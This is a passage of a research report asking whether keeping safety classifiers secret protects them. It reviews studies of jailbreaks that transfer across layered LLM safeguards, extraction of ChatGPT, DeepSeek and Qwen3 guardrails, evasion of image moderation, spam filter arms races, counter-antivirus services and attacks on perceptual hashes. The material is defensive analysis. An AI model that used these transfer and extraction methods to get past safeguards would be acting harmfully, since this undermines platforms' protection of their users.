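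McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested whether an attack transfers to a system with several safeguards. They screened a chat model's input with one classifier and its output with another, so a harmful request had to get past both classifiers and the model's own training. A standard jailbreak method never succeeded on their set of requests for severely harmful information. An attack on each layer in turn succeeded on 71% of the requests when the attacker could see which layer blocked an attempt. It succeeded on 33% when the researchers developed it on a stand-in system with different classifiers and then used it on the target.

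McKenzie and colleagues present the 33% as initial evidence that such attacks can work without access to the target. But their experiment did involve some access, because they saved time by trying attacks on the target's individual classifiers and choosing the most promising. They also built both systems themselves from public models and allowed up to 40 rephrasings of each request, only one of which had to work. On the other hand, they set the target's thresholds so strictly that it refused 15% of harmless requests, which few commercial services would tolerate. A more permissive system would presumably have been easier to beat.

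### Why the transfer rates differ so much

The experiments differ in the kind of change, the kind of error and the way of counting.

| Experiment | Kind of change | Error caused | Transfer | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Pixels, tuned to one guard's encoder | False alarms | 0.7–3.7% | Altered images |
| Furniturewala and Zubiaga, Jigsaw | Words, chosen with one model's gradients | Mostly false alarms | 1.8–3.1% | Attacks that fooled the small model |
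| Furniturewala and Zubiaga, ToxiGen | Words, chosen with one model's gradients | Both | 8.3–14.6% | Attacks that fooled the small model |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Text developed on a stand-in system | Misses | 33% | Harmful requests, up to 40 tries each |
| Jian and colleagues | Rewording of whole posts | Misses | 65.7–73.2% | Success rate on the original moderator |

A simple explanation is that pixel changes exploit the internals of one model, while rewording exploits a weakness that many models share. A tiny adjustment to a picture means nothing to a person and affects a guard only because of how its encoder happens to process it. A coded phrase for a gambling site has a real meaning that some readers recognize but many language models fail to detect.

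The explanation needs some refining, because researchers have known for years that images altered to fool one image classifier can also fool others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes that attacks can transfer when they alter the input that all models share, such as pixels or text, but that attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only between models that represent things in similar ways. In its experiments, attacks on internal representations worked as well as standard ones against the image classifiers they were made for, but didn't transfer to others. Similar attacks on language models didn't transfer either.

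The results in the table fit this account fairly well. Shi and colleagues targeted one encoder's representations and got almost no transfer. Jian and colleagues used only the moderators' answers, and their rewrites transferred best. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used one model's internals to choose words but produced ordinary text that any model can read, and their ToxiGen results fall in between. Five experiments with different designs can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a platform should worry more about rewording than about attacks computed from a public guard's weights.

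Attacks should also transfer more often between closely related models. OpenAI's public gpt-oss-safeguard, for instance, is related to its private Safety Reasoner. None of these experiments measured transfer between the two, so they don't show how much the public model helps an attacker against the private one.

### Copying a hidden classifier

An attacker who has no suitable public classifier can try model extraction, which means training a copy of the private classifier on its outputs for many queries. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the idea to 2016 work by Tramèr and colleagues, who copied simple models with a moderate number of queries. A year later, Papernot and colleagues trained a copy of an image classifier and used it to design altered images that also fooled the original. An attacker can practise on such a copy, but the resulting attacks must still work on the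 original.

The usual measure of a copy's quality is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which it agrees with the original:

fidelity = N(copy and original agree) / N(test inputs)

High fidelity doesn't necessarily make a copy useful for evasion. At the middle threshold, the hypothetical classifier from the start of this report flags 125 of 1,000 messages. A worthless copy that never flags anything agrees with it on the other 875, a fidelity of 87.5%. The choice of test inputs therefore matters a great deal. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that a copy can be accurate enough to be useful without reproducing the original's exact boundary between flagged and passed messages. An attacker looking for evasions needs the copy to be accurate near that boundary.

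*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes extraction attacks on the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The researchers trained a small open model to imitate each system's behaviour on jailbreaks and on prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a system's instructions. They report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in query fees.

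The matching rate measures how often the copy and the original choose the same answers on a multiple-choice test of values covering nine ethical and philosophical dimensions. Two chatbots may agree on most of these questions without having similar safeguards.

The copies did less well when Yao and colleagues compared the toxicity of their responses with that of the originals. On jailbreak prompts, with Llama Guard as the judge, ChatGPT's responses had an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the copy's had 0.201. The scores were closer for prompt injections, at 0.164 and 0.219. With GPT-4o as the judge, the copy's responses to injections were slightly less toxic than ChatGPT's. The copies picked up some of the originals' behaviour, but how much depends on the prompts and on which model judges the responses.

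It is also unclear what Yao and colleagues copied. A chatbot may fail to answer because a separate classifier blocked the request or because the chat model refused. Hackett and Garraghan (2026) note in *Behind the Refusal* that researchers attacking commercial systems from the outside often struggle to tell which happened. Yao and colleagues imitated each system as a whole, so their copies mix the two.

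Most importantly for evasion, the researchers didn't test whether inputs that got past a copy also got past the original. Their work shows that imitating some of a commercial system's behaviour is cheap, but not that spending $85 gives an attacker a reliable way around its classifiers.

### Changes that need no access

Some evasions work without access to the classifier. In the spam experiments described earlier, guessing innocent words from public text worked surprisingly well against filters the spammer had never queried.

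Commercial image moderation has a similar weakness. In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI with seven simple changes that ordinary photo software can make. They used no information about how the services work and didn't adapt the changes to any of them. To compare all three services, they took 1,000 pornographic images and counted only those that a service had flagged before the changes.

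The simplest changes, which have no adjustable strength, got between 0.8% and 44% of the flagged images past a service. The change that succeeded 44% of the time against one company's service succeeded only 6–8% of the time against the other two companies' services. For changes with adjustable strength, the researchers allowed only versions that kept the image fairly similar to the original by a standard measure. The most effective of these changes succeeded more than 30% of the time against all three services.

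Alecci and colleagues made about 600,000 queries to measure how often the changes work. An attacker would need far fewer, because someone who has read the result can apply a change and upload the image once, leaving no pattern of probing for the platform to notice.

The changes are visible, which limits how the pictures can be used. A visibly altered picture is a poor advertisement for a pornography site, although it may still serve to harass someone. The platform can also respond fairly directly, by checking for well-known changes or training its classifier on images that include them. The weakness is therefore more embarrassing than fundamental, but three private commercial services had it in 2026, and keeping their weights secret did not prevent it.

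The posts that Jian and colleagues collected support the same conclusion. Their writers had disguised them to get past moderation on Chinese platforms, presumably without testing them on GPT-5.5 or Claude, but those models still missed about a third. Some of the misses may have occurred because the models were instructed to avoid blocking harmless posts, but professional moderators had judged every post to be a violation.

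### What privacy does to the attacker's costs

A defender can accept all of this and still prefer to keep a classifier private. Attackers then have to test their attacks on the platform itself, where the defender can see them, and many of these attempts fail because attacks developed against other classifiers don't always work on the private one.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. If each altered item passes the private classifier with probability T, independently of the others, the expected number of blocked attempts for each success is:

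blocked attempts per success = (1 − T) / T

| T | Blocked attempts per success | Successes per account, if ten blocks close it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 33% | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 |

At a transfer rate of 3%, each success uses up about three accounts, which would ruin most spam campaigns. At 50%, an account lasts for ten successes, so keeping the classifier private inconveniences the attacker but doesn't stop them. The transfer rate for rewording is closer to 50%. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than these estimates.

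Extraction is also fairly easy to notice. Yao and colleagues trained their copies on sets of about 4,000 jailbreak or injection prompts, which ordinary customers don't send. They suggest that companies watch for such patterns, give less informative answers to suspicious queries and change their policies over time so that a copy goes out of date. Keeping the classifier private helps here because its owner can replace it without giving attackers the new version to study.

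McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which layer blocked a request. At the time of their research, the service for Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic disclosed this, and an attacker could infer it for OpenAI's GPT-5. If every refusal looks the same, the attacker loses the information that raised their success rate to 71%. But the transferred attack doesn't need that information, and it required only 40 rephrasings per request on the target system, so monitoring is less likely to catch it. It succeeded one time in three, which may be enough for someone who wants a single dangerous answer.

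McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make transfer harder by not releasing their safeguards, or "close siblings" of them, as open weights or through a moderation service. They also suggest training on private data or starting from an unpublished base model, so that the classifier differs from anything an attacker can obtain. This advice follows from the causes of transfer, but they didn't test how much it helps.

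Training a classifier on private data doesn't remove its underlying weaknesses. Jian and colleagues trained three small open models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real moderation platform, then attacked them by rewriting posts using feedback from the models. The attack succeeded 90.6–92.2% of the time before this training and 89.1–92.5% afterwards. The training may have made the models' mistakes harder to predict from the public versions, but an attacker who could query the trained models still found many.

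## What did spam and malware filters show?

Criminals have been trying to get past spam filters and antivirus software for more than twenty years, much longer than guard models have existed. Researchers and police have obtained some of the criminals' servers and manuals, so there is evidence of what attackers did as well as laboratory evidence of what they could do. The evidence is patchy, though, and some of it comes from people with an interest in defending their own filters.

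### How SpamAssassin reaches a verdict

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter whose rules anyone can read. Each rule looks for one feature of a message, such as a disguised spelling of "Viagra", and has a score. The filter adds up the scores of all the rules that match, as Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains, and flags the message if the total reaches a threshold, by default 5.0:

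s(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x)

Here rᵢ(x) is 1 if rule i matches message x and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the rule's score. Suppose three rules match, with scores of 2.4, 1.7 and 1.3. The total is 5.4, so the filter flags the message, but the spammer can get below 5.0 by removing any one of the three features. The arithmetic is the same as in the toy spam filter described earlier. The project sets the scores by training on real mail to keep both misses and false alarms low, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*

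The project considers 5.0 quite aggressive and advises internet providers to set a higher threshold. A higher threshold helps a spammer who tests messages at home, because content that scores below 5.0 under the standard rules also scores below it.

But SpamAssassin also checks blacklists of sending computers and databases of known spam, and it includes a filter that learns from the mail it receives. A spammer's private copy can't fully reproduce these parts, since their results depend on who sends the message, who receives it and when.

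### Which spam techniques died out?

The standard study of how spammers changed their methods is *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006) by Calton Pu and Steve Webb. They counted how often each SpamAssassin rule matched spam in each month. Their messages came from SpamArchive, a public collection that published more than 1.4 million spam messages between November 2002 and January 2006, according to *Introducing the Webb Spam Corpus* (Webb, Caverlee and Pu, 2006).

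Pu and Webb sorted 495 spam-filter rules by what happened to the features they detected. The features died out or nearly did for 236 rules, persisted for 64, and fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern for the other 195. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, reports these counts and repeats the study on a smaller collection from South Africa.

| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
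| Average messages per month | 38,889 | 3,385 |
| Rules whose feature died out | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Rules whose feature persisted | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Mixed or fluctuating | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

Both studies found that about half of the features died out, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Pu and Webb didn't publish their method of sorting the rules, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent one, and theirs counts a feature as extinct even if it was absent all along. Both studies also count rules rather than messages, so a trick that appeared in a tenth of all spam counts as much as one that hardly anyone used.

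Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. They turned off the blacklists and looked only at the content rules. The rules introduced in each release except the newest matched less and less spam after that release came out. The table gives the share of spam with certain features before and after SpamAssassin began to detect them.

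| Feature | Rule released | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| HTML with no plain-text version | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name typical of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

Of the ten persistent features that Calais Guerra and colleagues list, five concern how the sending computer introduces itself to the receiving mail server. A spammer can stop writing in capitals in a few seconds, but can't so easily make thousands of infected home computers look like a company's mail server. Spam from infected computers was probably also becoming more common in these years, which would raise the figures whatever the filters did.

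Calais Guerra and colleagues think spammers dropped their tricks after noticing that filters had caught up. That may be true, but the timing doesn't prove it. Most of the six SpamAssassin releases worked best on spam from the year before they came out. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006 and for less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007. Developers write rules to match the spam they already have, so the rules would fit old spam best even if no spammer ever read them. Tricks for disguising words with HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails, were already declining at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin released its rules against them in 2004. Other filters may have caused that decline, or spammers may have moved on for other reasons.

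Spammers also adapted at different speeds. In 2010, the newest filter release was the best match for about 60% of spam, and older releases were better for the rest. Some spammers were still using methods that filters had recognized for years.

### Does publishing a rule ruin it?

Mason (2005), in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, followed a single rule, which detected a particular format in the hidden markers that separate the parts of an email. It matched 17.5% of the project's spam from January 2004 to May 2005 and no legitimate mail. The developers added it to their public code repository in May 2004 and included it in an official release that September.

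The rule worked about as well as before during the four months when it was public but not yet released. Its effectiveness declined slowly after the release, and it was still catching a good portion of spam in May 2005. Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, chose this rule to show that some rules last a long time, so we can't infer from it how long a typical rule lasts.

Another contributor, Loren Wilton, is quoted in Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* as saying that a rule posted on the users' mailing list usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours and was virtually useless within a week. Wilton noticed no harm from describing a rule on the list or from leaving it in files that anyone could download. This is a developer's recollection rather than a measurement, and Wilton found the pattern strange.

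If Wilton is right, the important thing was whether spammers noticed a rule. Most of them presumably didn't study the filter's code, but a few read the mailing list, and some of those few may have written the software that the others used. Mason suspects that many spammers ran pirated copies of such software and couldn't get updates. He also thinks SpamAssassin was a minor target compared with a provider such as AOL, then one of the largest in the United States.

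### Did spammers test their messages on the public filter?

The best direct evidence comes from Cutwail, a network of infected computers that its operators rented to spammers. By one estimate, it sent 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. *The Underground Economy of Spam* draws on the contents of 16 Cutwail servers, which Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues obtained in August 2010 after asking hosting companies to shut them down.

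Each of Cutwail's control servers ran its own copy of SpamAssassin, a public spam filter. When a customer wrote a message, the server automatically put it through the filter, and the customer could edit it until it passed. This testing didn't get accounts blocked or give mail providers anything to notice.

It is much harder to say how well this worked. The servers recorded 1.7 trillion attempts to send a message, and the receiving mail servers accepted only 30.3% of them. But most of the failures had nothing to do with the wording. Invalid addresses caused 53.3% of the errors and blacklists of sending computers 16.9%, while notices that the content looked like spam made up about 3.5%. That low figure might mean that the testing was effective, or that most providers accepted the messages and then put them in a junk folder, which Cutwail's records wouldn't show.

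There is good evidence that a major criminal operation built testing against the public filter into its product, but only thin evidence that the testing got more spam into inboxes. One botnet is also too small a sample to establish how common the practice was.

### Closed filters at the large providers

After the release of Vipul's Razor, an open-source system that recognizes copies of known spam, spam messages began to include random text that made every copy slightly different. SpamAssassin's developers assumed that spammers had added it to defeat Razor and similar open systems. Spammers also adapted to the filters that large mail providers kept secret.

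The developers were wrong about the target of the random text. Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* reports that they later saw the documentation for a spam-sending program, which explained that the text was meant to get past AOL's secret system for recognizing copies. Mason (2004), in *Spam*, identifies the program as Send-Safe and notes that its manual didn't mention the open systems.

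Mason says spammers learned how closed filters behaved by opening ordinary accounts at AOL, Yahoo or Hotmail and sending themselves test messages. Lowd and Meek assumed this method in their experiments. The documentation proves that spammers had found a way to deal with AOL's filter, but the SpamAssassin project says only that they may have used test accounts to find it.

Secrecy didn't stop spammers from trying to get past AOL's filter, which protected the most valuable audience. It may still have helped, because testing through AOL accounts was slower than running a copy of the filter at home, and AOL could in principle watch for such tests. None of these sources compares an open filter with a secret one that protected the same number of people, so we can't tell how much secrecy delayed spammers.

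### Private scanning services for malware

Testing is harder for a malware author than for a spammer, because victims use many different antivirus products. Legitimate websites will scan a file with many of these products at once, but they share the files with antivirus companies, so an author who tests a new virus there gives it to the companies that will write the defence against it.

Scan4You was a paid online service that told hackers whether antivirus software would detect their malicious programs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, a jury convicted its operator, Ruslans Bondars, after a five-day trial, and the court sentenced him to 168 months in prison. The department said after the verdict that Scan4You let customers upload files anonymously and promised not to share information about the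 files with the antivirus community.

Scan4You was an oracle, in the sense used earlier in this report, with no penalty for a flagged query. The antivirus products were commercial and closed, but a customer could keep altering a file and rescanning it until no product detected it. The antivirus companies never saw the failed attempts.

Investigators took years to close Scan4You. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* recounts that the security company began looking into the service in 2012 and was in contact with the FBI from 2014. Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after the arrest of Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs. Martisevs later pleaded guilty. SecurityWeek reported that the court put the losses associated with the service at more than $20 billion, though some of the malware tested there would surely have done damage anyway.

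Demand for such services continued after Scan4You ended. On 27 May 2025, American authorities working with the Dutch and Finnish police seized AVCheck, which CyberScoop (2025) describes as a large-scale service for checking whether antivirus tools can detect malware. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* lists three other domains seized with it: Cryptor.biz, Cryptor.live and Crypt.guru. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* describes crypting as using software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to recognize. Criminals could therefore buy both crypting and detection testing from related services. The department linked these services to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment.

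These cases are the clearest evidence that real attackers value an oracle, because they paid for one and its operators risked prison to provide it. They also show that attackers could test against antivirus software in private even though the software was closed.

A published guard model lets an attacker do the same kind of private testing without using a criminal service. The police can seize a scanning website, forcing its customers to find another, but they have no comparable way to withdraw model weights that thousands of people have lawfully downloaded.

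### Two closed products that researchers learned from outside

In 2019, researchers showed that two commercial classifiers revealed more than their owners intended. Neither demonstration proves that criminals used the same weakness.

The first was antivirus software from Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, that used machine learning to detect malicious files. The software ran on customers' own computers, so the security firm Skylight Cyber could take it apart to study its model. The firm found that the model gave far too much weight to features typical of one popular video game. These features could outweigh clear signs that a file was malicious, and when the researchers added them to malicious programs, most of the programs got past the model.

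BlackBerry replied that the trick defeated only one component of the product. It then removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. Cylance had never published its model, but it had shipped a copy to every customer, which gave skilled attackers nearly the same access. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, however, Cylance could send a repaired version directly to its customers' machines.

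The other product was Proofpoint's Email Protection, a mail filter for companies. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide, according to the public vulnerability record CVE-2019-20634. The researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected enough of these scores to train a copy of the classifier. They studied the copy and learned how to write emails that the real filter would score more favourably.

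This was model extraction, and the headers revealed more than usual because they contained detailed scores instead of a simple pass or block. An operator can stop the leak by removing the scores before a message reaches anyone outside the security team. Existing copies of the classifier stay useful until the owner changes the original enough to make them inaccurate.

### What kept the filters useful?

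Spam filters and antivirus software remained worth running despite all this. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that SpamAssassin was about as effective at the end of a two-year period as at the start, although both the filter and the spam had changed. Several defences probably contributed, and some suit guard models much better than others.

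SpamAssassin's developers accepted that spammers could read their rules and decided to respond by publishing new ones quickly. Between its 2005 and 2007 releases, the project added 367 rules, more than half of the rules in the 2007 release. Mason wanted updates to arrive faster than full releases allowed, and the project built a tool to deliver them.

Spammers took this defence seriously. In *The Tricks of the Trade*, Iedemska, Stringhini and colleagues translated Cutwail's manual from Russian and found that it advised customers to keep each mailing short so that filters would have less time to update. Much of the manual's mathematics was wrong, so it is better evidence of what spammers worried about than of what worked.

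Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, found that filters trained on older messages performed less well on new ones. Guard models will presumably get worse too if their owners stop updating them, although new slang and jailbreaks may not appear at the same rate as new spam.

Nobody can recall a guard's published weights, but a platform can limit the harm by switching to a new version. The attacker's copy of the old version is then a less reliable guide to what the platform will block. However, many operators won't upgrade promptly, and an attacker can download the new version on the same day they do. A new version trained from the old one may also have many of the same weaknesses. Retraining and testing a guard takes much longer than adding a rule to a list, although a guard that reads a written policy can get a new policy within minutes.

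A bigger problem with the analogy is that fast updating works best against attackers who need to succeed many times. If a spammer sends 10 million messages at a steady rate over ten hours and the filter learns to recognize them after two, the update stops 8 million of them. But if someone wants a single set of dangerous instructions from a chatbot and gets it on the first day, an update on the second day protects only against the next person, because it can't take the answer back.

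**Sender reputation.** Blacklists filter messages by the computer that sends them, regardless of content. Within three hours of coming online, a Cutwail computer had a 46% chance of being on at least one blacklist, and within about 18 hours the chance was 90%. The blacklists were public, and Cutwail's computers checked them regularly to see whether they were listed. Knowing that a computer was listed didn't help, because the spammers couldn't change its history. They had to keep finding new machines, and they did, averaging about 121,000 addresses online each day.

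This defence also works well for a company that runs an AI model as a service. The company can limit new accounts, check identities for sensitive uses and close accounts that keep getting flagged, whether or not its guard is public. Reputation is less useful against someone who has practised on a downloaded guard and needs only one success from a clean account. It does not help when people run both the model and the guard on their own computers, because they can turn the guard off.

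A spam filter trained on one person's mail differs from everyone else's. A doctor's filter may pass messages about drugs that an accountant's would block, so a spammer learns little about either filter by testing messages on his own account. Users also want the filters they train to work.

A chatbot's user may be the attacker, so a guard that learned from each user's behaviour could learn to let that user through. The guard would have to be trained on data from the whole platform instead. A forum could train a public guard on posts that its moderators had removed, so that the original weights would predict less accurately what the forum's version blocks. This should help mainly against attackers who test their content without querying the forum's version, because Jian and colleagues easily evaded such retrained models by querying them.

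Layers of defense help most when they check different things and an attacker can't test them all in private. Cutwail's copy of SpamAssassin could show whether a message's wording would pass, but the message still had to come from a computer that wasn't on a blacklist. BlackBerry made a similar point about Cylance's other components.

An AI company can do the same by using a public guard as one of several checks and keeping others on its own servers, such as account monitoring or a second classifier with a different design. A small forum that downloads a guard and uses it alone, at the default threshold, has none of these other protections.

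## How has secrecy worked in detecting child abuse images?

Companies have kept their tools for detecting child sexual abuse images far more secret than SpamAssassin's rules. They have better reasons for secrecy, because missing an abuse image does more harm than letting through an unwanted email. The image keeps circulating, and investigators may never learn about a child who is still in danger.

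Publication also offers fewer benefits than usual. Abuse images are illegal to possess, so researchers who downloaded a classifier couldn't lawfully test it on them or train it on more of them. Offenders already have the images and could test the classifier much more thoroughly.

Failed attempts to evade detection are also much riskier for people sharing abuse images than for spammers, who may lose an email account. American companies must report the abuse images they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. As long as the detection tool is private, offenders can test it only by uploading images, so trying 1,000 variations of an image to see which one gets through would be very risky.

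### Known images and new ones

Platforms detect copies of known abuse images with perceptual hashing, the method mentioned earlier that gives similar images similar fingerprints. Each fingerprint is a string of bits, and the distance between two of them, h and h′, is the share of bits that differ:

D(h, h′) = N(bits that differ) / N(bits)

An upload matches if its fingerprint is less than a set distance from any on the platform's list. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, cite earlier findings that many ordinary edits change less than 10% of the bits, while most pairs of unrelated images differ in more than 30%. In a 256-bit fingerprint, such edits change at most 25 bits and such pairs differ in at least 77, so a platform can set its limit between the two.

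Some unrelated images will still match by coincidence. A platform that compares 10 million uploads with a list of a million fingerprints makes 10 trillion comparisons, so even a one-in-a-billion coincidence would happen about 10,000 times. People should therefore check possible matches, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends.

Perceptual hashing can't detect a new image, because the list has no fingerprint for it. To detect new images, a platform needs a classifier, which estimates from the picture itself whether it shows abuse. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, explains in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that classifiers have become more important because of AI-generated images and sextortion, in which offenders threaten to share sexual pictures of their victims.

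### Three hash functions

A matching system has two parts, a hash function and a list of fingerprints, and its owner can keep either or both secret. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers that they need both parts and that some suppliers provide only one. Microsoft, Facebook and Apple made different choices about keeping the hash function secret.

| Hash function | Developer | Year | Fingerprint | How outsiders get the function |
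|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft | 2009 | 1,152 bits | By signing a secrecy agreement |
| PDQ | Facebook | 2019 | 256 bits | By downloading it |
| NeuralHash | Apple | 2021 | 96 bits | By extracting it from an Apple device |

More than 70 companies use PhotoDNA, according to Madden and colleagues. Eligible companies can now get a free sublicence through the Tech Coalition, an industry group. The secrecy agreements evidently didn't stop large companies from adopting the tool, but they may have put off smaller ones. ROOST complains that hash matching in general has little documentation and opaque procedures for getting access.

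Customers also had little evidence of how well PhotoDNA worked. Steinebach (2024) found that detailed information about it was still scarce fifteen years after its release. His journal article, *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reports that PhotoDNA handles common processing such as compression well, but some other changes less well.

PhotoDNA's design didn't stay secret. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives the first published mathematical description of a function that produces the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images, and identifies several weaknesses in the design. CyberInsider reports that the researchers coordinated with Microsoft, which confirmed that at least some of their attacks work on the version now in use. The researchers' public account leaves out some details for safety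 reasons.

The design stayed secret for seventeen years, although nobody knows whether an offender worked it out earlier. The secrecy also prevented outside experts from examining the design before dozens of companies depended on it. Replacing it now would be slow, because someone would have to compute new fingerprints from the original images, which few organisations may lawfully hold.

Facebook published PDQ, a function that computes image fingerprints, in 2019, so any platform or researcher can run it without asking permission. Publishing the function didn't reveal which images are on anyone's list, and platforms still have to get lists from organisations such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that runs a reporting hotline. An offender can use PDQ to measure privately how much an edit changes an image's fingerprint, but OpenAI still recommends PDQ to developers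 alongside PhotoDNA.

**NeuralHash.** In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. This meant putting the hash function, NeuralHash, on the phones. Outsiders extracted it from Apple's software that month, and others quickly produced collisions, which are pairs of different images with the same hash. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes a later experiment in which researchers also extracted the model from a Mac. Apple updated the function and kept the new version confidential, but eventually dropped the plan. As with Cylance's antivirus software, it is hard to keep a model secret once every customer has a copy.

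Collisions create a different danger from evasion, because someone could send an innocent person a harmless-looking picture that matches the list, or flood a platform's reviewers with such pictures. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) warns that a leaked list would make it even easier to produce false matches in large numbers. It recommends restricting public access to the list but having an independent body check that nobody has added lawful material to it.

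An independent check matters because the owner of a secret system could misuse it. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023) examines how a scanning model on people's phones could also recognise faces without their knowledge. Phone owners can't rule this out unless someone inspects the model. The argument is weaker for a platform that scans uploads on its own servers, since it can already see them.

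### How well do the hash functions resist attack?

Researchers disagree about this, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much effort an attacker can put in. Madden and colleagues tested the fingerprinting functions PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 ordinary photographs. Their simulated attacker could see the fingerprint of each altered picture but not how the function computed it. The attacker could make about 5,000 queries per picture and could distort the picture only slightly.

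None of their attacks gave a picture nearly the same fingerprint as another, chosen picture. Changing a fingerprint enough to avoid a match was easier. The most successful attack did this for most of the pictures with PhotoDNA, about a quarter with NeuralHash and 1% with PDQ. Madden and colleagues conclude that all three functions are notably robust, but this seems to overstate PhotoDNA's robustness.

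PDQ, the published function, did best in this test. But the three designs differ in many ways, so we can't credit publication for the result. The query limit is also unrealistic for PDQ, because attackers can run it themselves. In an earlier study that allowed up to 8 million queries, attacks on PDQ succeeded for 73% of pictures.

The test also shows that secrecy around PhotoDNA gave little protection by 2024. Madden and colleagues ran the tests with executable copies of the functions and did not need the source code, so an offender with such a copy could do the same.

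As a defence, Madden and colleagues suggest flipping a tenth of the bits in each fingerprint at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a small change helped. This reduced the highest success rate against PhotoDNA to about a quarter of pictures. If two fingerprints differ in a share d of their bits and the owner flips a share q of one of them, the expected distance becomes:

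D = d + q − 2dq

With q = 0.1, an edited copy at distance 0.1 moves to 0.18 and an unrelated image at 0.3 moves to 0.34. The gap between them narrows from 0.20 to 0.16, so the defence makes matching somewhat less reliable. It also works only if attackers can't get a copy of the function without the random flips.

More recent work suggests that limits on the attacker explain why the 2024 test produced no matching fingerprints. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, describes collisions in both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA found without using their inner workings. Keeping a design secret therefore doesn't prevent collisions, although people found them quickly for NeuralHash, which suggests that having the model helps a lot.

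### What do fingerprints reveal about the images?

If someone could rebuild an abuse image from its fingerprint, a leaked list of fingerprints would harm the children in the images again. Microsoft originally said nobody could reverse PhotoDNA's fingerprints, but a later blog post suggested the fingerprints might contain enough information to reconstruct the images.

Madden and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from their fingerprints by training a model on pairs of the two. The model had some success with PhotoDNA, which has the longest fingerprints, when all the images were of the same kind, such as handwritten digits or celebrity faces. Even then, the reconstructed faces weren't good enough to identify anyone. With more varied images, it failed for all three fingerprinting functions. The reconstructions probably depended heavily on what the training images had in common.

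A fingerprint can still reveal something about a picture without a full reconstruction. In two earlier studies, researchers could tell from NeuralHash fingerprints what kind of object a picture showed, while a study of PhotoDNA found that its fingerprints resisted this. Lists of fingerprints are much less dangerous than the images, but these results and the risk of deliberate collisions are good reasons not to publish the lists.

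### Secrecy about performance

Companies that sell classifiers for new abuse images have traditionally kept both the weights and the error rates private. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, count fewer than five such classifiers on the market. Among platforms that disclose which outside classifier they use, most name either Safer, from the non-profit Thorn, or Google's Content Safety API.

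There are two main ways to build a classifier for child abuse images. A developer can train it on confirmed abuse images, with the help of an organisation that may lawfully hold them. Or the developer can combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which avoids the need for illegal material but misses abuse images that contain no nudity or in which the victim doesn't look like a child. François and colleagues say that a platform's engineer usually can't find out which method a supplier used, let alone how often the classifier fails on different kinds of image. In their experience, organisations often give up on these tools because they can't evaluate them.

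François and colleagues want suppliers to publish model cards, short documents that set out a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Model cards have been common elsewhere in AI since researchers proposed them in 2019. François and colleagues attribute the delay in adopting them in child safety to weak competition and to each supplier's reluctance to be the first to publish imperfect figures.

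### OpenAI's image classifier

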